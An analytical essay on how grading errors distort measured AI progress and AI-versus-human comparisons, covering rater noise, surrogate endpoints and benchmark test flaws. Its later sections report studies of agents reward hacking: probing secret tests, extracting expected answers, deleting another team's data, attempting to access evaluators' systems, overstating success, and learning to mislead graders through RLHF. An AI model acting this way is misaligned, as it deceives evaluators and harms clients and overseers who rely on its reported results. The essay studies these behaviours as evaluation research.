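The trend over time was about a fifth flatter among the less attentive raters. At a pass rate of 60%, their ratings show a rise of about 8 points a year instead of 10. This gap is three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The slope for duration was no flatter, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a similar effect. The less attentive raters may also have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that rater error can make progress look noticeably slower, and even the raters who passed every check presumably made some mistakes.

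The order in which raters saw the answers may also have affected the estimate. It was fixed until early February 2026 and random after that. The slope for duration was −0.36 in the first period and −0.24 in the second. Mertens and colleagues note that random order, the better method, gives the flatter slope, which supports their conclusion. But if the order caused the change, a detail of the grading procedure altered their central estimate by a third. The tasks and raters in the two periods may also have differed.

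### How much error would produce a flat slope

Suppose the true slope is −1.08, as in the software and research tasks, and mistakes by raters are the only reason it appears as −0.27. Near a pass rate of 50%, with equal rates of false passes and false fails, the slope in log-odds shrinks to 1 − a − b of its true value. Therefore

1 − a − b = 0.27 ÷ 1.08 = 0.25

and the two error rates have to add up to about 0.75. Raters would have to pass 37.5% of bad answers and fail 37.5% of good ones. Since coin flips would give error rates that add up to 1, these raters would be three-quarters of the way to guessing. If the mistakes came instead from symmetrical noise in the 1-to-9 ratings, reliability would have to be about 0.06.

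Two independent raters this inaccurate would agree on a pass or fail only 53% of the time. Professionals who compared deliverables for GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time. That was a different judgement, but if the raters in the survey were equally consistent and their mistakes were independent, each would be wrong about 18% of the time. Error rates of 18% in both directions would flatten a true slope of about −0.42 to the estimated −0.27. That true slope would still be much flatter than −1.08. Mistakes that both raters share would not lower their agreement, so the real error rates could be higher.

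Fewer mistakes would be enough if most were of one kind. If the true pass rate on a typical task were 90%, and raters failed a third of the good answers but never passed a bad one, the reported pass rate would be 60% and the slope would be near −0.27 for tasks of that length. But the curve would bend, because the reported pass rate would fall by 4 points from tasks of about 17 minutes to tasks of 2.75 hours, and by another 10 points from there to tasks of about 27 hours. Mertens and colleagues found a nearly straight line, so this explanation fits their results poorly.

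Random mistakes by raters are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two slopes, but the claim that they cause no material bias is less convincing. If reliability were 0.5, the observed rise from 60% to 70% would correspond to a true rise from about 64% to 77%, or 13 points instead of 10.

The standard error of the duration slope is only 0.017. It accounts for chance and for a harsh rater marking down all five answers, but not for wrong passes and fails. Mertens and colleagues had more than 60,000 ratings, enough to make up for the precision lost to noise, but a large sample doesn't correct the flattening of the slope.

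### Errors in duration

Mertens and colleagues tested a different source of error, the raters' estimates of how long each task takes. Duration is the explanatory variable, so Hausman's iron law applies and errors in it would also flatten the slope. They started with a true slope of −1.08, added random error to the reported durations, and recalculated the slope 1,000 times for each amount of error. To flatten the slope to −0.27, half the durations had to be wrong by a factor of more than 5.5. For a one-hour task, an error of that size would mean reporting about five and a half hours, or eleven minutes. They considered such large errors implausible.

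However, they treated the reported durations as true and added error to them, when the reports already contain any real error. The middle 80% of reported durations run from half an hour to 25 hours, a fiftyfold range. If part of that range is error, a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 would be enough to flatten the slope by three-quarters. The true durations would then span only about a sevenfold range, which seems narrow for tasks that include both writing restaurant bills and designing a nine-month training programme. So the conclusion may well survive, but by a smaller margin than the figure of 5.5 suggests.

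The two kinds of error also compound. If the rates of false passes and false fails added up to 0.5, they would halve the slope, and duration errors of about a factor of two would halve it again. Together they would explain the entire gap. Mertens and colleagues prefer another explanation, that most office work differs from the more clear-cut tasks in the software data. The ratings don't rule this out, and having several people rate and time the same tasks would show how much of the gap is left for it to explain.

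### Which results are most exposed

Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task models can do at a given pass rate doubles about every 2.7 months. This figure depends on the ratio of the duration slope to the trend over time (0.301 × 0.308 ÷ 0.411 ≈ 0.23 years). Random grading mistakes flatten both by roughly the same proportion, so the ratio should change little, although among the less attentive raters only the trend was flatter. Such mistakes do shrink the estimated yearly rise in the pass rate. Mertens and colleagues still prefer the yearly rise as a measure of progress, with good reason, because when the duration slope is nearly flat, even a trivial improvement makes the doubling time very short.

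The projections for 2030 are even more vulnerable to rating errors. The logit model assumes that pass rates will approach 100%. If raters wrongly fail 10% of good answers, the observed rate can never exceed 90%, so even a perfect model could not score in most of the projected range of 88% to 97%. The projection could still be right about true performance, but only if mistakes in today's ratings are rare.

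Mertens and colleagues expected noise to reduce the explanatory power of their regressions, which is very low. Their pseudo-R², a rough equivalent of R² for logit models, is about 0.005 with task duration as the only factor and at most 0.017 with release dates added. Noise is probably not the main reason these values are so low. By the rule for ordinary R², ratings with a reliability of 0.5 would halve explanatory power, so perfect ratings would raise 0.017 only to about 0.034. Success mostly depends on things other than how long a task takes and when the AI model came out.

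A slope can also be accurate when duration explains little of the variation in pass rates. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the answers into 100 groups by duration and compared the groups' average pass rates, duration explained 37% of the variation. With 10 larger groups, it explained 91%, because averaging removed more of the noise along with real differences between tasks. The slope changed much less, from a drop of 5.1 points per tenfold increase in duration with 100 groups to a drop of 6.4 points with 10.

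### The imagined average worker

A score of 8 means an answer is as good as an average worker's, but no rater saw an answer written by a worker. The 49.7% of answers that scored at least 8 met a standard that each rater had to imagine. Some raters may have pictured a colleague's work on a good day, and others the worst report they had to correct.

Suppose the same raters had scored answers by experienced workers, written under the same 700-word limit. Models with a 60% pass rate would be almost level with the workers if 65% of the human answers had passed, but far behind if 95% had. The human answers would also have shown how often the raters reject work that a competent person considers finished. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if raters made the same mistakes about AI and human work.

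## When grading error biases the comparison between AI and human workers

Mertens and colleagues collected no answers from people, so their view that grading error causes no material bias applies only to comparisons between tasks and between AI models. To compare AI with human workers, an evaluator has to assume that work of equal true quality gets the same grade on average, whether AI or a person produced it. If it doesn't, the error is *differential* and favours one side.

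### Equal work, unequal grades

Suppose paralegals make 100 lease tables and AI agents make another 100, and in each group 60 are good and 40 are bad. The grader wrongly fails 10% of the good tables in both groups. It wrongly passes 5% of the paralegals' bad tables but 30% of the agents', perhaps because the agents' mistakes look more plausible.

| | Paralegals | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Good tables that pass | 54 | 54 |
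| Good tables that fail | 6 | 6 |
| Bad tables that pass | 2 | 12 |
| Bad tables that fail | 38 | 28 |
| Observed pass rate | 56% | 66% |

The agents appear to be ten points better, although the two groups did equally well. Grading more tables would make an evaluator more likely to believe this false difference. With 100 tables per group, the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so a careful evaluator would attribute it to chance. With 10,000 per group, it is almost 15 times its standard error, and the same evaluator would wrongly conclude with confidence that the agents are better.

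Error that is equal for both groups does much less harm, because it shrinks a gap without reversing it. If the grader had passed 30% of the bad tables from each group, both would have scored 66%. Unequal error can reverse the order. Paralegals with a true pass rate of 70% would score 64.5%, below the agents' 66%, and would need a true rate of about 72% to match the agents' score.

If both groups have the same true pass rate *p*, the false gap in favour of AI is

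(1 − p) × (AI's false-pass rate − people's) − p × (AI's false-fail rate − people's)

In the example, the false gap is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 points. If 95% of the tables were good, the same false-pass rates would produce a gap of just over one point. As work improves, differences in false-pass rates matter less and differences in false-fail rates matter more.

The simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show how the direction of the bias can change. When tests caught 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the odds ratio was typically 9% too high, which made the vaccine look weaker. Swapping the two rates made the odds ratio 4% too low. But when the tests also flagged 1% of healthy people as cases, the vaccine looked weaker in every scenario, even when the missed cases alone would have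 made it look stronger. Healthy people presumably far outnumbered the sick, so a small error rate among them had a large effect.

### Whether a grade means the same for both

Psychologists call a strict version of this condition *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

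F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the true level of whatever the test measures, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with the same true level, scores must follow the same distribution in every group. Comparing group averages requires only that these test-takers have the same average score in every group.

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat a language model's scores on human intelligence or personality tests as measurements of human traits, because nobody has shown that the tests measure the same thing in models as in people. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The objection is weaker for a lease table, because a client who wants correct dates doesn't have to believe that the agent and the paralegal share any trait, but the client still needs a 90% score to mean the same thing for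 both.

A gap in grades between AI and human workers doesn't show that grading error differs between them, because one group may be better. Test designers face the same problem with individual questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) describes differential item functioning, where a question works differently for groups of equal ability, and notes that the classical check for it requires first matching the groups on ability. Similarly, an evaluator has to establish the true quality of some work from each group, for instance by comparing every row with the leases, before judging whether the grader treats both groups equally.

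### Surrogates in medical trials

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they compare treatments. Waiting to see who dies can take years, so many trials measure a *surrogate endpoint*, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate endpoint, under which a valid test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. To make this workable, Prentice required the surrogate to predict the true endpoint and to capture the whole effect of treatment on it. The second requirement means that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their estimate of the risk of death. Tumour shrinkage fails this requirement if one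 of the drugs has life-threatening side effects, because that drug can kill patients without affecting the tumour.

In the lease example, the two kinds of worker are the treatments, the grade is the surrogate and true quality is the endpoint. The grade fails Prentice's requirement because, among tables with the same grade, quality still varies with who made them. A passing table is good 96% of the time if a paralegal made it (54 of 56), but 82% of the time if an agent did (54 of 66).

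Even when a grader has the same error rates for AI and human work, a pass can be more reliable for one group than for the other. Suppose the grader passes 30% of bad tables and fails 10% of good ones, regardless of who made them. If 80% of one group's tables are good and 60% of the other's are, then 92% of the first group's passing tables will be good, compared with 82% of the second's. The better group still scores higher, so an evaluator can tell which group is better. But a client deciding whether to rely on one passing table should consider who made it.

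*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Checking them requires data on the true endpoint, and researchers use surrogates to avoid collecting that data. Evaluators of AI can more often check a sample of work thoroughly.

A surrogate that works for one set of treatments may fail for another. Prentice noted that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a grading method that separates good paralegals from bad ones may not work for comparing paralegals with AI agents.

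Grades can correlate perfectly with true scores within each group and still put the wrong group ahead, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) demonstrates with a graph. For example, if a paralegal's true score always equals the grade and an agent's true score is always 80% of it, the grades will rank the paralegals correctly among themselves, and likewise the agents. But agents with an average grade of 80 will have a true average of 64, below paralegals with an average grade of 70. So showing that a judge ranks AI models as experts do provides little evidence that the judge can compare AI with people.

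The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case of a misleading surrogate. Doctors expected drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats after a heart attack to prevent sudden deaths, but the trial found that two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. It gave patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed either one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then made the opposite mistake by applying the result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

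### Work shaped to suit the grader

Developers train AI models partly on grades from people or other models. This improves the qualities graders notice but does little to remove defects they miss.

Redrafting work until a checker accepts it can inflate an agent's grade. Suppose 60% of the agent's drafts are good, the checker passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, and the final grader judges exactly as the checker does. Every draft the agent submits will pass, but only 82% will be good. Compared with submitting the first draft, redrafting raises the share of good work by 22 percentage points and the pass rate by 34. In the latest results from the Remote Labor Index, a second agent reviewed drafts similarly, but people graded the final work and probably noticed different things than the agent did.

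Paralegals also learn what their supervisors check, so some of this effect cancels out. But an agent can write ten drafts in the time a paralegal needs for one, so the effect probably still favours AI.

Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long list of instructions, mostly about layout, such as converting each page to an image and checking for cut-off text. Its win rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. An evaluator who cares only whether the figures are right would be wrong to count the whole gain, although clients do want tidy reports and the instructions may also have improved the content.

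Polish can mislead graders even when nobody is trying to impress them. It takes a paralegal time to lay out a table of lease dates well, and those who take that time often check the dates too. If 90% of careful paralegals and 30% of careless ones submit neat tables, and half of all paralegals are careful, a neat table raises the chance that its maker was careful from 50% to 75%. An AI agent can produce a neat table whether or not it has read the leases, so a grader who still takes neatness as a sign of care will overrate its work. This bias should fade as graders get used to AI, and could reverse if they begin to distrust anything polished.

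### Tests written around one person's solution

Automated tests can favour either the human or the AI. Developers often write tests to check their own fix, so that fix passes, while an agent's fix that works equally well may fail over a detail not specified in the instructions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found such tests in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, along with tests that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

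Overly strict tests raise the agents' false-fail rate, and weak tests raise their false-pass rate. These errors cancel out at only one true pass rate, so a benchmark that was accurate on average for last year's agents could underrate this year's better ones.

### One attempt against several

A comparison can be unfair even if the grader judges every output correctly, because people and AI may have worked under different conditions. Tasks in GDPval, including the professional's finished work, went through an average of five reviews, and the professionals revised them along the way. The models got no such feedback. The professional also wrote the request and so knew exactly what it meant.

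METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives the same warning about code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked the maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept agents' code changes. It noted that the comparison with people was unequal because the agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback.

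If an agent gets 60% of tasks right on the first attempt and can fix half of its failures once a reviewer points them out, it will reach 80% after revision. Comparing its first attempts with people's revised work would understate its performance under the same conditions by 20 points. However, 60% is the relevant figure for a client who plans to use the agent's work without reviewing it.

Conditions can favour AI instead when an agent gets several attempts and the evaluator counts only the best. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each of three independent attempts will succeed at least once 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). *How Is Automated Research Evaluated* (2026), a survey of research benchmarks, notes that MLE-bench varies the number of attempts and that RE-Bench compares agents with experts at stated time budgets. Stating the budgets lets readers choose the comparison that matches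 how they would use the agent, though it doesn't settle which comparison is fair.

### Which people, and how hard they tried

The result also depends on which human workers the evaluator recruits. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write GDPval tasks. Applicants needed a record of promotion and recognition, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. A model that ties with this group would probably beat an average worker in the same job, so GDPval may underrate AI as a substitute for ordinary workers.

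Unmotivated participants bias the comparison in the AI's favor. If a fifth of the participants rush and get 10% of tasks right while the rest get 70%, the group will average 58%. An AI model that scores 60% will appear to beat people, even though it does worse than the people who tried.

Some participants may also use AI without saying so. Suppose the true pass rates are 80% for people and 60% for agents, but agents made 30% of the tables attributed to people. The measured human pass rate will then be 74%, and the measured gap will be 14 points instead of 20.

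Evaluators sometimes base the human baseline on work that somebody has already accepted, which leaves out people's failures. METR's baseline consisted of 47 code changes that software projects had already accepted. When maintainers reviewed these changes again without knowing who had written them, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. This is fairer than comparing agents with a human score of 100%, but it assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the old changes, which could have raised the human acceptance rate.

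*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to describe their human baselines, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what incentives they had to do well, and how their test differed from the AI's. These details help readers work out which side a bias favours, though they don't remove it.

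### A few severe failures against many small ones

People and AI may also differ in how serious their mistakes are, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Suppose paralegals make a mistake in 20 of 100 tables, and each mistake costs the client $500. Agents make a mistake in only 10 of 100 tables, but one of those mistakes causes a missed deadline that costs $100,000, while the other nine cost $500 each. The agents have the higher pass rate, 90% against 80%, but their mistakes cost $104,500 in total, compared with $10,000 for the paralegals.

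There is little evidence on whether AI makes catastrophic mistakes more often than people do. Experts judged about 3% of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's to be catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. But Patwardhan and colleagues did not report the same ratings for the professionals' work. They also note that their estimates of the time and money AI saves leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

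Graders may also overlook unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. A lawyer who has reviewed paralegals' work for 20 years knows to look where people tend to make mistakes. Few paralegals invent a clause, so the lawyer may not think to check whether a quoted clause exists. This would favour agents until the lawyer had seen enough of their work to know what to look for.

### When equal error is a reasonable assumption

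Equal error is most plausible when two workers make similar mistakes and the grader can't tell whose work is whose. Two versions of one developer's model may come close to equal error if they do the same tasks and the same blind grader scores both. Given enough tasks, the grades should then rank the two versions correctly but understate the gap between them.

Models from different developers may not meet this condition. METR found that GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality, which a test that only runs the code would miss. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 excelled at appearance and GPT-5 at accuracy, so a grader who skimmed would favour Claude more than a grader who checked the figures would. An automated grader may also favour models related to it. Patwardhan and colleagues' grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models.

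The same problem can affect estimates of progress if newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose the leading models in the survey by Mertens and colleagues had not improved, with 55% of their answers good throughout, and raters always failed 10% of good answers. Raters would have had to go from passing 23% of bad answers to 46% to produce the reported rise in the pass rate from 60% to 70%. Such a large change seems unlikely in about 15 months, so better-hidden mistakes probably explain only part of the rise. To find out how much, someone would have to check a sample of old and new answers more thoroughly than the raters did.

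## Evidence on defects that output grades miss and good work they fail

METR did a more thorough check of this kind for code, in which maintainers rejected most of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. Other researchers have found the opposite error, including one grader that failed nearly half of the work that experts judged successful.

### Code that passes its tests but not a review

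METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that people had screened for unfair tests. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects, of the twelve in the set, supply 95 of the tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 47 human fixes that the projects had *merged*, or added to their main code. Nobody told them which were which.

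The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions. They also gave a reason for each rejection and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable. METR made the review a little easier for the agents by deleting stray debugging files and telling maintainers not to object if a change lacked new tests. The maintainers did not have the automatic checks that usually run on a new change, but they knew the changes had passed a set of tests.

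METR's counts imply that the models' changes passed the tests on about 56% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted them on about 21%, a gap of 35 percentage points. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

The maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting a change that passed the tests:

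- *Code quality*: the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.
- *Damage elsewhere*: the change fixed the bug but broke something else.
- *Core functionality*: the change did not properly fix the bug.

A company that only wants the bug fixed might accept untidy code, and by its standard the code deserved to pass. The other two faults are false passes by anyone's standard. The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more fixes that passed the tests and didn't work. Claude Opus 4 had few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only in code quality, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests.

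The gap was 43 points for pytest, 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so differences between the projects can't be separated from differences between the reviewers.

METR also converted both sets of results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These figures are rough because most of the tasks are similar in length.

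METR reports only weak evidence that the tests also exaggerate progress. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

The 24 points don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. All five models are now more than a year old. The bugs were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average.

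### What the 68% baseline assumes

Dividing by 68% gives the true share of good AI changes only if all 47 human changes were good, so that every rejection of one was the reviewer's mistake. Reviewers must also have rejected good AI changes at the same rate and never accepted a bad one.

Maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68, the share of old human fixes they accepted, gives an estimate that 54% of the AI changes were good. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad changes, the true share would be lower, at 47% ((0.37 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10)). If they let some of the human fixes through because they recognised them, and would have accepted only 60% of good changes they had never seen, the true share would be higher, at 62%.

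Some of the human changes may have deserved rejection, perhaps because the projects have become stricter. If 84% of them were good and reviewers accepted 81% of good work, the acceptance rate for human changes would still be 68%. Only 46% of the AI changes would then be good, although that is still 54% of the human figure of 84%. An adjusted score is therefore safer to read as a comparison with merged human work than as the share of AI work that is good.

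The maintainers' other ratings suggest that many of the rejections were over details. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, and they rated about 85% of the changes as at least 80% of the way. METR repeated its analysis with 80% as the pass mark and again found that the models' scores fell by about half.

The sample of 47 changes is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. That alone means the gap could be anywhere from 18 to 30 points.

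The human changes scored 100% on the automated tests because SWE-bench uses only tests that the developer's own fix passes. To learn how often the tests reject good human work, someone would have to give a second developer the same bug description and run the tests on that developer's fix.

### Passing by cheating

An agent can also pass by pursuing the grade instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking* or cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and ran each variant five times.

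| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four models with freely available weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The margins of error are wide enough that the order near the top could easily change. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

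These figures show that a grader who misses cheating will overrate some models far more than others. They are not false-pass rates, because some attempts to cheat don't fool the grader and Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tricking a scoring program. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. A grader who checked only the free space would have passed the agent's work.

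Cheating also seems to be common on hard tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If a model appeared to succeed on half of those tasks, its success rate without cheating would be 42% or less. If cheating is rarer on short tasks, undetected cheating also makes success appear to fall less steeply with task length than it does.

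What agents know about the grading also affects how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. So when agents work in teams, false passes can come in clusters, and an evaluator learns much less from a hundred runs that share a record of past work than from a hundred separate ones.

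Once evaluators find a cheat, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 50% if the evaluator discards those runs. The choice can matter much more than that. METR (2026) reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
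|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of its figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure is fair to a client, who did not get the work, but it can understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

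Other evaluators also refuse to give credit for cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a coding benchmark that scores a run zero if the agent looked up a source containing the solution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reads the transcripts of its published tests by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate the results.

In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. A flag that the model steals from the grading software is identical to one that it finds by legitimate hacking, so a grader needs the transcript to tell them apart. Every model that AISI checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

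When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI used an LLM to search the traces and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. It believes that no undetected cheat has affected its published scores, but its hand reviewers could have missed one.

None of these studies measured how often people cheat on the same tasks, though freelancers paid by the task also have reasons to take shortcuts.

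### Answers that win approval

A grader who cannot quickly check an output may accept it because it is persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes this worse in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge the models' programming solutions and answers to questions about long passages.

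"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports that after models were trained on human feedback, people approved more of their answers, but the models got no more of them right. The training was not intended to make the models deceptive. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming tasks. If half the answers to the reading questions were wrong both before and after training, that increase alone would have raised the pass rate by 12 points.

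The models in that experiment are now old, but agents still overstate their success. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. LLM judges can also accept such claims. In a study of web-browsing agents, a shopper asked for the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

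This later evidence doesn't show that training on approval is the cause. To show that, someone would have to repeat the before-and-after comparison with a current model. The graders would also need a realistic amount of time, because a client with a whole afternoon would probably catch some of the mistakes that people missed in ten minutes.

### Correct answers in the wrong form

The cereal example comes from *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which tests the graders of web agents. Agents built on four models did tasks such as shopping online and updating work schedules, producing 1,302 traces. Six experts looked through the screenshots and actions and decided whether the agent had succeeded. A second expert judged some of the traces again and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

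The benchmarks' official graders are sets of rules, and they recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and failed because the rule required those three words and nothing else. These were the success rates on WebArena, one of the benchmarks:

| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | LLM judge |
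|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules were too harsh, and the judge, built on GPT-4o, was too generous. The rules failed an estimated 46% of good runs and passed 9% of bad ones, while the judge failed an estimated 11% of good runs and passed 23% of bad ones. These estimates combine the rates above with the share of each grader's passes that the experts confirmed. Errors of this size shrink a true difference between two agents to about 45% of its size under the rules and about 65% under the judge, according to the formula for pass/fail error.

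The formula assumes that a grader makes the same mistakes about every agent, but both graders' mistakes varied by agent. The rules took 24 points off the best agent's success rate and only 4 off Qwen's. As a result, both the rules and the judge ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts had GPT-4o nine points ahead. Lù and colleagues don't explain the difference, but some models may have answered in full sentences more often than others.

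A grading program can fail to find the correct answer even when that answer is a single number. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) gave 153 questions about data to LAMBDA, an agent system that writes and runs its own analysis. Its replies mixed code, tables and commentary, and often ended with numbered suggestions for what to do next. One reply contained the correct answer, 4.4, but the numbers in the suggestions that followed made it unclear which number was the answer.

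A person read all the transcripts and found that 72 of the 153 answers were correct, or 47%. Automated graders gave very different results:

| How the grader found the answer | Correct answers it recognised | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Took the last number in the reply | 19 of 72 | 12% |
| Looked near words from the question | 62 of 72 | 41% |
| Had a language model read the whole reply | 70 of 72 | 46% |

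In all three cases, the system also reminded LAMBDA to state one number if its answer was missing or unclear. It sent reminders on 98 tasks. Without them, the language model recognised only 25 of the correct answers, a success rate of 16%. A client who needs a figure for a report might find the original replies annoying, but would not conclude that the analysis was wrong.

None of these graders passed any of the 81 wrong answers, but with so few cases the true false-pass rate could be as high as 4%. The person who labelled the answers could see the automated grades while checking excerpts, which may have increased the agreement. The graders and the labeller all compared the final number with the same answer key, allowing a difference of 2% or 3%, so the study could not detect a right number that came from a bad method, or a wrong number in the key.

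### Tests that reject working code

METR assumed that any change that failed SWE-bench's tests was bad. As a partial check, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid fix for only one task. The sample was small and not random, so the true share of tasks with wrongly failed fixes could be several times higher.

OpenAI advised developers to stop relying on the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a leading model had repeatedly failed and found 59.4% of them flawed. That is 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that the instructions did not mention. In 18.8%, they checked for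 features unrelated to the described bug.

The two findings can both be right. METR's agents were weaker, so more of their failed changes were actually bad, and a change can be wrong even if the test is unfair. As models improve, good work that tests wrongly reject makes up a larger share of failures. For example, if tests reject 10% of good work and all bad work, good work makes up 13% of failures when 60% of the work is good, and 66% when 95% is good.

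OpenAI's audit also found that several models could reproduce the original developers' fixes exactly, which suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training. A model that passes this way may not be able to fix a new bug. Its memorised passes raise its score, which partly offsets the false fails that lower it.

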